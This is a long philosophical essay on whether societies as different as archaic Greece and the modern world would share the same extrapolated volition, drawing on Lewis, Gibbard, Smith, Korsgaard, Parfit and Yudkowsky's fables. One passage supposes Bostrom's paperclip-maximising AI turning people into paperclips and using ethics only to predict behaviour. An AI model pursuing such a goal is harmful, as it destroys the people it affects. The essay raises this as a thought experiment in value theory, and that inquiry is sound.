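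Williams also warns that we seldom know a motive is truly absent. When a patient denies any interest in his health, we may still suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We should be at least as careful about the Greeks. Earlier in the *Iliad*, Hector tells his wife that his greatest dread about the fall of Troy is that a Greek will lead her away into slavery. A slave-owner moved by this had something in his S from which an argument against slavery could start, though he would still have needed some disposition to care about other men's wives.

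### When "we" turn out to differ

David Lewis, who contributed to the 1989 symposium, defined value so that it depends on people's motives. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. On this theory, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. For example, if Fred hates Steve but wishes he didn't, he may desire to harm Steve without valuing it. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which one fully grasps what having the thing would be like.

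Much then depends on who "we" are. *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (Marques 2019) quotes Lewis's answer. When Lewis calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it, or, if that is false, that everybody nowadays is. If that is false too, he may have to leave out some peculiar people on distant islands, or mean only himself and the person he is talking to, or in the end only himself. He calls this commitment "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

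Lewis does not predict whether we and the archaic Greeks would value the same things. Something can be a value for all mankind if full acquaintance with it would lead both us and the Greeks to desire to desire it. Otherwise, Lewis falls back on "everybody nowadays", which excludes the Greeks.

Marques reports an objection from the philosopher Andy Egan. If "we" always means everybody, there may be no values, because there may be nothing that everyone would respond to in the right way. If "we" can mean a smaller group, there will be values for us and values for them, and it becomes hard to say what the two groups disagree about when one calls something a value and the other denies it. Marques accepts that values may be relative in this way and tries to explain the disagreement differently. She thinks there is plenty of evidence that people's evaluations differ, most clearly in taste and humour.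 But that evidence comes from people who lack full imaginative acquaintance, so it doesn't establish how small the group would have to be under Lewis's ideal conditions.

Lewis denied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

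People who all care about children disagree about the father at the river. Philosophers have also imagined people who would want something monstrous no matter how much information and argument they were given. Following the English philosopher G. E. Moore, Gibbard holds that two people could agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree morally, and that the one who was wrong need not have misunderstood a concept or made a mistake in logic. In a 1999 essay he imagined a Caligula, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula's beliefs are true, his plans are perfectly coherent, and he can follow any argument we give him.

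Coherence is a hard standard to meet. Gibbard describes a puzzle due to Richard Zeckhauser, in which you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol but can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove a single bullet from a pistol that holds no others, but orthodox decision theory implies that they should pay more. The four-bullet game gives the same chances of death as a game in two stages. You first play with three bullets and can't remove any. If you survive, you play with two and can pay to remove both. You would surely pay more to remove two bullets than to remove one, if either payment empties the pistol. Gibbard accepts the orthodox answer, though he grants that experts dispute it.

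Consistency can therefore overturn a strong intuition, but not Caligula's aim of making as many people suffer as possible. A person whose choices meet the usual conditions of consistency chooses as if maximising the expected value of some scale U. For a kind woman, U might be minus the number of people who suffer. If she must choose between two people certainly suffering and an even chance of six or none suffering, the expected values are −2 and −3, so she takes the first. Caligula's scale is −U, which makes the same options worth 2 and 3, and he takes the second. His preferences are hers reversed, so if hers never go in a circle, neither do his. The other standard conditions carry over in the same way, so no test of consistency alone could pass her and fail him.

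Making the facts more vivid might not change what Caligula wants. Most of us would be horrified if we fully imagined a victim's pain, but Caligula wants to know how much it hurts. Someone might object that nobody can truly grasp another person's pain without wanting it to stop. That may be true of most people, but if so, most people share a disposition to be moved by others' pain, which is a starting motive.

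The philosopher Sharon Street calls such figures *ideally coherent eccentrics*. In her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so she seems committed to saying that Caligula has reason to torture people. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her answer is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can still call what Caligula does immoral, but it doesn't follow that he has reason, all things considered, to stop.

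Street's 2009 paper on these figures, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, takes its title from an example of Parfit's. A man cares about his future pains as the rest of us do, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs about what the pain will be like. Street asks us to imagine him in more detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts one possibility, in which his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday is no longer in the future, and he bitterly regrets the operation he has scheduled. His earlier self may even have had to plot to make sure he would go through with it. It is then doubtful whether he is coherent over time. If he doesn't mind the agony even while it lasts, he is more coherent but also much stranger,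 and our sense of what he ought to want may be a poor guide.

Parfit could say that Caligula is mistaken too, because other people's agony gives anyone a reason not to cause it. But Caligula would change only if something in him responded to this argument, or if the extrapolation procedure made him accept it. Unless the procedure does that, premise 4 is false as a claim about all possible minds.

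Gibbard's Caligula, though, is a hypothetical character stipulated to be coherent, informed and cruel, so he is not evidence about human beings. The real emperor presumably had many false beliefs and conflicting desires, and extrapolation might have changed him a great deal. Even if a few real people would stay cruel under full information, a society could include them without being cruel as a whole.

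Caligula may also be a misleading example of how human societies differ. People can disagree about the father at the river without being cruel or strange. They could all grieve for whichever children he didn't save and still weigh a daughter against two strangers differently. If a difference between us and the Greeks survived full information, it would more probably be of this kind. We would have to study actual people to find out whether any would survive.

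## What makes a moral argument correct

The argument that every society has the same extrapolated volition assumes, in its third premise, that the correct moral arguments are the same for every society. Whether that is true depends on what "correct" means, even though the premise sounds as safe as the claim that the correct proofs in geometry are the same everywhere. Suppose someone says to a slave-owner: "You would think it an outrage if anybody sold your neighbour's son. The boy you are about to sell does not differ from him in any way that matters. So selling this boy is an outrage too."

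Information can settle part of this. The owner may not have known that the two boys are equally clever and equally frightened. But one was born to a free man and the other to a captive, and the argument is correct only if that difference doesn't matter.

On one reading, whether the difference matters doesn't depend on who is listening. If it doesn't matter, an owner who thinks it does is mistaken, just as he would be if he denied a theorem. On another reading, an argument is correct for a person if he would endorse being moved by it. The theory of extrapolated volition described on LessWrong is close to this second reading. It uses conditions that we ourselves would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds". A passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion that touches on CEV, makes a related distinction between two possibilities. The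 responses of idealised people might track moral facts that hold anyway, or they might make those facts true.

If correctness doesn't depend on the hearer, premise 3 is true, and people who have followed all the correct arguments will presumably share their moral beliefs. But they will share their wants only if those beliefs move them, which premise 4 takes for granted. If correctness depends on what the hearer would endorse, the correct arguments are much more likely to move people, but each society may have a different list of them. The set of correct arguments, A, then varies with the starting motives, m, and the function becomes

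E(m, F, A(m), r)

Giving societies X and Y "all the correct arguments" would now mean giving A(m_X) to X and A(m_Y) to Y. This is easy to miss if we switch between the two readings, picturing a single list for everybody when we consider premise 3 and arguments that are sure to move people when we consider premise 4.

### Moral belief and motivation

In 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry thanked a Quaker correspondent for a book against slavery. Henry agreed that slavery was wrong, but he owned slaves and found it inconvenient to live without them. "I will not, I cannot justify it," he wrote.

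*Motivational internalists* hold that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more averse to stealing than they would otherwise be. *Externalists* think a person could believe it and be no more averse than before. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought on whether future people will come to aim at what is good, neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalism is true, a society could agree on the right moral beliefs and not act on them. If internalism is true, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them want to give something up. Extrapolation addresses only the second problem, by supplying the arguments whether or not anybody wants to hear them.

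Henry's letter fits both views. An externalist can say that his belief didn't move him, and an internalist can say that it moved him less than his comfort did. So internalism alone isn't enough to defend premise 4. In the duelling example, X at first preferred duelling to abstaining by 7.6 to 4.8. If X becomes convinced that duelling is wrong, and this belief takes 2 points off duelling's total, X still prefers duelling by 5.6 to 4.8. The belief would have to take off more than 2.8 points to change what X wants most.

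The philosopher Michael Smith defended a more demanding connection in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As he explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he held that a person who believes something is desirable but doesn't desire it is incoherent. The person can become coherent by changing either the belief or the desire. An extrapolated Henry would keep the belief because of the correct arguments, so his desire would have to change.

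This is probably the most promising way to defend the claim that every society has the same extrapolated volition. It requires moral truths that don't depend on the hearer, arguments that would convince every ideal reasoner of them, and a rule of coherence strict enough that the new desire prevails. The procedure would also have to impose coherence on people who don't mind being incoherent. But Yudkowsky's 2004 definition changes a person's character only in ways the person wishes for. Henry sounds ashamed of himself, so he might have welcomed the change, but another owner might not have cared. The theory on LessWrong instead denies that a valid moral argument must move everyone who hears it, since a machine that wanted only paperclips would go on making them.

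### Smith on what fully rational people would want

Smith's 1994 book also contains the best-known argument that ideal reasoners would come to want the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out Smith's conditions for being fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes using one's imagination, making no mistakes about means and ends, and trying to make one's desires coherent and justified as a whole. It also requires freedom from depression and similar states. Smith did not require rational people to want anything in particular. If he had required them to want less suffering in the world, they would all have wanted it, but as Hubin (1999) points out in *Converging on values*, that agreement would have been trivial.

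Some people like beer and others like wine, and no argument will change that. Smith's claim allows for this by treating such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the wine bar. But Sobel notes that people do not treat all of their preferences this way. Someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would enjoy it. Sobel follows Allan Gibbard in calling such a commitment an *ideal*. For Smith's convergence to occur, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and have the same ideals.

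Honour is a good test case because people may value it in different ways. For some it may be a taste, so that a man who stopped caring what the neighbours thought would have no reason to fight. People in another society might say that such a man would be contemptible, and that they want themselves to fight even if they someday stop caring. Two societies with equally strong feelings about honour could differ in this way, and it isn't clear what mistake in reasoning either would have made.

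Smith argued that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Smith's historical examples included slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, according to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019). Sobel replied that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained errors of fact or logic, were aimed at people in no position to object, or persuaded for reasons unrelated to their merits. They also often took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, so they may only have shown those people what they agreed on. Forethought gives examples of agreement under pressure. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after years of conflict with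 the US government.

To support Smith, we would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments and true information. Sobel doubts that anyone has collected such cases. The history is therefore weak evidence for convergence, but it isn't evidence against it, because the causes that can force people to agree can also keep them disagreeing.

Hubin gives some reasons to expect the opposite. Suppose two people want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. As they systematise their desires, they may find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both may end up wanting everyone to flourish. But nothing in the process would make either of them want the same things as someone like Caligula. Reflection might even make people's desires differ more. One person might start out wanting a slightly more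 progressive income tax than another, and after each has worked out what lies behind that preference, one might want a radically equal society and the other laissez-faire. There might also be two equally good ways to systematise the same set of desires, in which case even a single person would have no unique set of fully rational desires.

Hubin allows that actual human beings might converge, but he thinks this might be because they are human rather than because they are rational. Convergence among humans would be enough for two human societies to share the same extrapolated volition, though it would not satisfy Smith, who wanted convergence among all possible rational beings.

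Smith now thinks his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his own views coherent and finds grounds that satisfy him for rejecting the other's premises, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. One of them may have relied on premises that deserved no credence, but we can't say which without knowing what is really desirable, and Smith had defined that as whatever ideal reasoners converge on. In the book he had tried to avoid this circularity by blaming failures to converge on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what either of these is without assuming what is really desirable. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* had already argued that his reply was inadequate in the case of Gilbert Harman's successful criminal,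 who does well out of crime and has no desire to stop.

### Korsgaard on what every agent must value

Immanuel Kant held, in Smith's summary, that people have moral reasons simply because they have the rational capacities of agents. If so, a Greek slave-owner already had everything he needed to reach our conclusions, whatever he wanted. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard made the best-known recent case for this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996).

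Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason, and they find reasons in their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, citizen or soldier. A soldier can step back again and ask why being a soldier should matter to him. He may give that identity up, but he can't give up all of them and still have reasons to act. He needs one because he is a reflective being, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature his humanity. So if he values anything, he is committed to valuing his own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If my humanity gives you a reason not to hurt me, yours gives me a reason not to hurt you.

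By Korsgaard's argument, a Greek slave owner who thought anything worth doing would have to value the humanity of his slaves. Many critics object to the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing theirs. The owner might agree that his humanity matters to him and that his slave's matters to the slave, and see no contradiction in pursuing his own aims. Korsgaard thinks this treats reasons as private, and that reasons can't be private. But the owner and the slave can understand each other's reasons without sharing each other's aims.

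In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His practical identity seems to oblige him to do terrible things, just as a mother's obliges her to look after her child. Korsgaard accepted that he is obliged in a sense, but thought that if he kept reflecting, he would find he had to give up the role. This prediction about where reflection leads depends entirely on the claim that reasons are public.

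David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if certain rules come with being an agent, a person can ask why he should care about being one. He could be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without the aims that Korsgaard thinks action involves. Defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency, since opting out would itself be an action. Enoch answers that being unable to opt out of agency doesn't give a person a reason to follow its rules.

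Smith has since made his own argument from agency. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in feeding off its host. Smith thinks agents come with such a standard too, and that an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. If reasons came only from a person's own coherent desires, a woman of thirty might have most reason to spend the savings she will need at seventy, and other people might have most reason to get in her way. Such agents would be fragile. Smith therefore gives the ideal agent two further desires. It wants everyone to be able to learn how to get what they want and to get it, and it wants not to interfere with anyone's doing so. All possible ideal agents would share these desires, though they could differ in many others.

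This is a smaller convergence than Smith hoped for in 1994, but it would matter a good deal in the Greek case, because an owner with a strong desire not to interfere with anyone could hardly keep slaves. It is unclear how he would acquire that desire. Smith argues that people who lack it fall short of a standard for agents, but a Greek owner could accept that and still have no motive to meet the standard. Extrapolation would give him the desire only if he wants to be an ideal agent or if the procedure makes him one. Ideal agents also have to weigh the two desires against each other and against everything else they want, and Smith requires only that the two desires be "suitably strong".

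### Parfit's ideal conditions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for convergence in beliefs. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what they ought to do and have reason to do if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This convergence mattered a great deal to Parfit. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) quotes him as saying that if none of us could recognise normative truths, "we could not rationally believe that there are any".

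Much moral disagreement comes from ignorance or bias, but experts in moral philosophy still divide into Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists. Parfit tried to show that the best versions of their theories agree, and he compared the three groups to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. In his version of Kantianism, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. He argued that these are the principles that would make things go best if generally accepted, which are the ones rule consequentialists recommend. They are also very likely to be the principles nobody could reasonably reject, as contractualism requires.

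Baumann grants that the theories might reach the same verdict on every act but objects that they would still explain those verdicts differently. All three might condemn selling the boy. A consequentialist would say it is wrong because principles that allow such sales make things go worse, and a Kantian because not everyone could rationally will those principles. These explanations compete, and if the theories agree on every verdict, we can't use the verdicts to tell which is correct. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when incompatible theories fit all the same observations. Baumann argues that Parfit, in trying to defend moral truth, may have given its opponents a new argument.

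The objection is serious for Parfit's view of moral truth, but weaker against the claim that societies would converge. X and Y agreed about duelling and then disagreed about blunted swords. A society of Parfit's Kantians and a society of his consequentialists would never find a case they disagreed about, because their principles agree about every act. They might care about different things for their own sake and still want the same acts done.

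A bigger difficulty is that all three theories begin from some concern for everybody, whether for everybody's consent or everybody's good. Parfit's argument also needs the claim that everyone has strong reason to want what is best from an impartial point of view. A Greek who puts the glory of his own house first would reject that claim, and probably none of the three theories offers an argument that starts from what he cares about. Even if he came to believe the claim, he might not be moved to act on it, and Parfit himself distinguished sharply between having a reason and having a motive.

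Sharon Street doubts that reflection would lead people to moral truth. According to Chappell's *Knowing What Matters*, she argues that natural causes shaped our moral intuitions without any influence from moral facts. Since many different moralities are coherent, it would be a "striking coincidence" if those causes had led us to the true one. Parfit answered that merely possible disagreement in ideal conditions is a much weaker challenge than deep actual disagreement. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he simply asserts this, and asks what new evidence we gain when a possible view turns out to have real advocates. That is a fair question for someone defending moral truth, but actual people do matter more than invented ones like Caligula if we want to know about the Greeks.

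### The slave-owner

In one online discussion of CEV, a participant proposed that slave-owners in the nineteenth-century American South would, on reflection, have come to value black and white people about equally. Otherwise, the participant argued, either the facts justify racism or the owners' basic norms of reasoning were radically unlike ours. Perhaps they didn't care on any deep level whether their moral intuitions were consistent, or they gave no weight to intuitions that involve empathy. The participant considered both justified racism and such different reasoning implausible, and concluded that the owners' views would have had to change.

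We can dismiss the first option. The facts do not support racism, and much of the defence of American slavery depended on false claims about enslaved people. A slave owner who learned the truth would lose many of his arguments.

The list is incomplete, however. Another participant asked what would follow if a slave owner valued white supremacy for its own sake. The first replied that education can change even terminal values, and pointed to how quickly such attitudes had disappeared. But a war ended American slavery, and many of the people who held the later attitudes had never owned anyone, so this history is weak evidence about whether argument would have changed the owners' values.

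The weight someone gives to empathy is a starting motive rather than a norm of reasoning in the ordinary sense, and it can vary by degree. A slave owner could reason just as we do and feel for the people he owned, but care more about his family's standing. He would fit neither of the first two descriptions, and full information would not necessarily lead him to accept equality.

Consistency may help less than we would hope. The owner who hears about the neighbour's son believes that selling that boy would be an outrage, that the two boys don't differ in any way that matters, and that selling the other boy is acceptable. These beliefs are inconsistent, and he can fix that by giving up any one of them. We want him to give up the third, but he may give up the second and decide that being born free matters. If we ask how he would feel had he been born to a captive, he may answer that it would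 then be right to sell him, though most owners would probably have hesitated to say so. R. M. Hare, who based his moral theory on this kind of question, called a person who gives that answer a *fanatic* and thought fanatics were rare.

Henry's letter suggests another possibility, that an owner might accept that slavery is wrong and still want its benefits. A third participant in the discussion did not expect the owners' extrapolated volition to allow slavery, because the historical arguments for it were so poor, but would not have been hugely surprised if it did. That guess seems about right, but it may not apply to archaic Greece. Owners there could take captives in war without believing that they belonged to an inferior race, so correcting false beliefs about race would remove very little of their case for slavery, though it would remove much of the American owners' case.

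### Argument and manipulation

An extrapolation procedure can't count everything that would change a person's mind as a moral argument. LessWrong gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. If such patterns counted, one might turn a slave-owner into an abolitionist and another might turn us into slave-owners. The result would then depend on which pattern somebody chose to show, rather than on what the person wanted.

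More ordinary influences raise the same problem. Hassan describes an experiment by M. A. Sherif, who projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it appeared to move. People judging alone reported very different movements, but their reports converged when they had to describe the movement to a group. In another study, Chinese men aged 18 to 26 were more likely to accept an unfair offer if an attractive woman made it. Two societies could come to agree through influences like these without either learning anything about morality.

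One possible rule is to exclude any method of persuasion that would work equally well for the opposite conclusion. This rule is fairly neutral between societies, and it excludes the spirals, the attractive speaker and the wish not to stand out, while admitting a valid proof. It has trouble with appeals to the imagination. Priam moved Achilles by making him think of his own father, but someone who wanted Achilles to keep Hector's body could have made him think of Patroclus, the friend Hector killed. If Achilles heard both appeals, which one moved him would depend on what he already cared about.

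The other obvious rule is to let the hearer decide which influences count as legitimate arguments. A man who learns that he agreed with a speaker because she was beautiful will usually want to withdraw his agreement. We would have to ask him before the influence works, because someone who has stared at the spirals may be delighted that he did. But his earlier standards may be odd too. A slave-owner might regard pity for slaves as a weakness to guard against, and so class a vivid account of a slave's suffering as manipulation. An abolitionist would say that the account showed the owner what he had been refusing to see. If each hearer decides, the two get different lists of arguments, and the owner's list leaves out the one most likely to change his mind.

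We can't decide which arguments are legitimate by picking the ones that lead to the right conclusion. Hubin makes this point about Smith's "correct deliberation". If it is supposed to determine what is valuable, we can't define it as whatever leads people to value the right things. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on the hearer can say that the account of the slave's suffering is legitimate because it reveals one of them. But the owner will ask how we know that, and our answer will rely on arguments he already considers manipulation.

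A compromise would be to admit only the arguments that both societies accept as fair, the overlap of A(m_X) and A(m_Y). Both would then hear the same arguments, and premise 3 would be true of that shorter list. But the list might leave out whatever each side thinks most important. If the people of X believe that young men learn what is disgraceful by being shamed by their elders, and the people of Y think shaming is bullying, the shared list contains no shaming. The people of X could complain that Y's standards had excluded the way they become better. Yudkowsky's own definition would include social pressures that make people kinder, and the people of X might say that shaming is one of them.

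## How different two kinds of beings would have to be

The reader who raised the question on LessWrong could think of one way for two societies to have different extrapolated volitions, which is that they might consist of fundamentally different kinds of beings. Whether this exception applies only to aliens, or also to human societies such as the archaic Greeks, depends on how much of a difference counts as fundamental. Writers have imagined several minds that would still disagree with ours given full information, and some of them are more like us than one might expect.

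### Imaginary beings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how it would turn sand, water, air and eventually people into paperclips. It would use what it learned about chemistry to make more paperclips and what it learned about ethics to predict people's behavior. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* pairs it with a machine that wants only to make pencils. The two machines could agree on every fact and still want to use the same planet differently.

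Heylighen doubts that a real intelligence could be like this. To act in the world, a mind has to pick out what matters from endless possibilities, and he argues that no physical computer could do this by calculating the value of everything on a single scale. Living things manage because natural selection has given them many rough guides, such as a dislike of bitterness that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. If he is right, we are unlikely to meet a paperclip maximiser, but evolution still gives different species different guides. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) points out that the smell of excrement repels us and attracts dung flies.

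Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles, though none of its members can say what makes a heap correct. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. An ancient leader called Biko built a heap of 91, and his followers copied it. Over the centuries, educated people came to reject 91, which is 7 × 13, and people scattered even Biko's original heap of gemstones. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103, since 19 × 103 is 1,957.

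Biko's followers and their descendants disagreed about 91, but they had the same extrapolated volition on the subject. Anyone who cared about correct heaps and had seen the 7 and the 13 would have given up 91. Someone who expects the archaic Greeks to accept our view of slavery is in effect comparing them to Biko's followers.

Richer and better educated pebble-sorter civilisations have agreed about more and more heaps, but it doesn't follow that any sufficiently intelligent machine would refuse to build a heap of 8, as the pebble-sorters assume. The machine might easily work out that they mean prime numbers and still have no wish to build a prime heap. A commenter asked readers whether seeing that 8 is incorrect would make them devote their lives to sorting pebbles. Michael Smith's argument from moral progress has a similar weakness, since people who come to agree through argument may have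 shared a passion from the start.

A small change to the fable also shows how alike two peoples could be and still disagree. Suppose one country wants prime heaps, and the other rejects a heap only if some smaller number from 2 to 10 divides it exactly. The two rules agree on every heap from 2 to 120, so the difference could go unnoticed for thousands of years. They first disagree at 121, which is 11 × 11. The second rule also accepts 1,957, so the philosopher's demonstration that it is 19 × 103 would not have persuaded the half of the combatants who followed that rule.

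Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes beings who share much of our morality. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a species whose members each have about a hundred children and eat nearly all of them, although the children can already talk and protest. The aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". Their ancestors began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the whole tribe's young in one pen. The tribe could not grow enough food for all the young, so it culled them and punished any parent who tried to spare a child. The emotions that enforced this rule later came to support honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe as well.

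These aliens understand cooperation between strangers and excuse honest mistakes. They could have made killing their children unnecessary by altering their bodies to have one child each. They chose not to because they had come to see the sacrifice as the central truth of life. Yudkowsky's clause about becoming "the people we wished we were" would not lead them to stop, since a parent who hesitated would presumably wish to be firmer. One reader thought the aliens were on a different path to the same ultimate morality as ours. Another replied that the two moralities overlap on honest mistakes and cooperation but would never converge on eating children.

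A third species in the novella, the Super Happy People, want to abolish suffering and would alter human minds to do it. Most of us also want less suffering, so the Super Happy People differ from us mainly in what they would give up to achieve it. The novella isn't evidence about what actually evolves, because Yudkowsky has said he needed baby-eating aliens for his story and worked out their evolution afterwards.

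### The psychological unity of humankind

Yudkowsky does not think human societies could differ from one another as these species do. He argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that all human beings share their complex mental machinery, as Tooby and Cosmides had before him. His reason is that a complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes working together, but new genes arise one at a time. If gene B is useful only with gene A, B gives little advantage until most of the population has A. Once nearly everyone has both, a gene C that depends on them can spread. So evolution builds complex machinery out of parts that almost everyone already has.

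Sexual reproduction stops part of a population from evolving a complex adaptation that the rest lacks. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Even that person would pass on only about half of the set to each child. Natural selection can hardly favour a combination that almost never occurs and that reproduction usually breaks up when it does. If 99 per cent of people carried each gene, about 94 per cent would have all six (0.99^6 ≈ 0.94).

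Only the details can vary. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky allows one exception. He says men and women can differ in more complicated ways where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions, because neither sex can replace the other.

Commenters found gaps in the argument. One pointed out that B can spread even if only a fifth of the population has A, as long as B does no harm by itself. Its advantage is then a fifth as large, which may be enough. Another mentioned the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which only some males imitate females. Even so, the conclusion looks safe for the Greeks. Only about a hundred generations separate us from the seventh century BC, and Yudkowsky estimates that even a single gene takes a few hundred generations to displace its rivals, so a new mental organ has not had time to evolve. Yudkowsky also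 cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, such as telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous.

If "fundamentally different kinds of beings" means beings with different inborn machinery, we and the Greeks are not fundamentally different. But that alone does not show that we would end up wanting the same things.

### What shared machinery leaves open

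One of Yudkowsky's commenters objected that everyone may have the mental machinery for pity and still feel very different amounts of it. Some psychopaths may feel none. Tooby and Cosmides accept that genes make people differ by degree. But X and Y, the two societies in the duelling example, also differed only by degree. Such inborn differences exist within every population and would probably mostly average out between two large populations. If one society cares far more about honour than another, the cause is more likely to be upbringing.

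The unity argument allows for differences caused by upbringing. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's *innate psychology* from their *manifest psychology*, which is what the innate machinery produces in particular circumstances. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet, but no diet will turn her into another species. They also consider the claim that girls learn how to behave by watching their parents. For this to work, girls would need an inborn mechanism that tracks what each parent does and makes them copy whatever their mothers do more often than their fathers do. Girls everywhere could share this mechanism and still grow up to behave differently at funerals, depending on whether their mothers wail or keep silent.

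Yudkowsky conceded, in reply to a reader, that his principle does not hold for artefacts or for *memes*, the ideas and practices people pick up from one another. Unlike evolution, people can change many parts of a design at once, so a society can have an elaborate code of honour, with its own insults, ceremonies and penalties, that no other society shares. A child can also learn the whole code, but inherits only half of each parent's genes. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says that characters in 1950s films seemed stranger to him than most of the aliens he had seen in films of his own time.

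People can come into conflict because of the psychology they share. Parents everywhere love their children, so each wants the best for a different child. Hector and Achilles are both capable of grief and loyalty, but Hector wants Troy to stand and Achilles wants it to fall. A commenter thought that if people mostly want to promote their own ends, the wishes they have in common may be few and not very interesting.

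A shared motive can settle a dispute if one side has misunderstood what the motive requires. Biko's followers and their critics shared a passion for correct heaps, and it settled their dispute over 91. Another commenter's argument therefore goes too far in claiming that whatever all human beings share is irrelevant to moral disputes between them because both sides already have it.

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* considers a harder human case, a psychopath who is offered a pill that would make him care about other people. Yudkowsky thinks the psychopath still shares our moral frame of reference if he would take the pill once fully informed. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his own ability to care was damaged. He grants that some psychopaths might refuse. Still, he would say that two minds have nothing to argue about only when one is a paperclip maximiser,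 and he warns against saying this about people whose arguments we dislike.

Readers applied the test to other cases. One expected that many ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths if the social consequences were minor. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. Presumably many gay men would refuse, and there is nothing wrong with them. So people can keep wanting different things even when none of them is damaged or misinformed.

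We can try the same test on the Greeks. Suppose we offered a fully informed Greek warrior a pill that would end his love of glory, and offered ourselves a pill that would give us that love. If either side would accept, we might end up with the same motives. If both would refuse, each side endorses the motives it has, and the psychological machinery we share has not been enough to make us agree.

In a later LessWrong rerun of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a participant was more hopeful about justice in particular. They held that if two people at their rational best cannot persuade each other that a rule is fair, justice does not require it, and the two must look for other rules they can both accept. The participant thought humans would probably find some because of their psychological unity, but that humans and aliens might not have any to find. This seems plausible, but people can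 agree on fair rules and still want different things.

### The species or the person

In another LessWrong exchange, a participant predicted that their own extrapolated volition, their wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would all be quite different. A second participant replied that this depends on what the procedure takes from each mind. If it identifies the standard mental architecture of the species and works out what would be best for that kind of mind, the differences between the four people would not affect the result. If it starts from each person's current values, the results would probably differ. The second participant thought Yudkowsky's original proposal was closer to the first approach, but admitted that some of this was their own interpretation.

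We can add the distinction to the function E. Let h be the mental design that human beings share, and let c be a person's culture and upbringing. The person's starting motives are then

m = D(h, c)

where D stands for the process of growing up. If we extrapolate particular people, we compare

E(D(h, c_Greek), F, A, r) with E(D(h, c_modern), F, A, r)

and the results may differ because c does. If we extrapolate the species, we calculate E(h, F, A, r) once and give the same answer to everybody. The Greeks and we then agree by construction, and nothing we could learn about the Greeks would count against it.

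The first participant objected that this would not be their own extrapolated volition in any useful sense, and doubted that there is a standard human architecture specific enough to build a utopia for. Tooby and Cosmides's account of development gives this doubt some support, because inborn programs depend on the environment for much of what they produce. Asking what h wants before it has had an upbringing may be like asking whether a female ant is a worker or a queen before she has been fed. We could add a standard upbringing to the calculation, but a Spartan and a Quaker would choose different ones.

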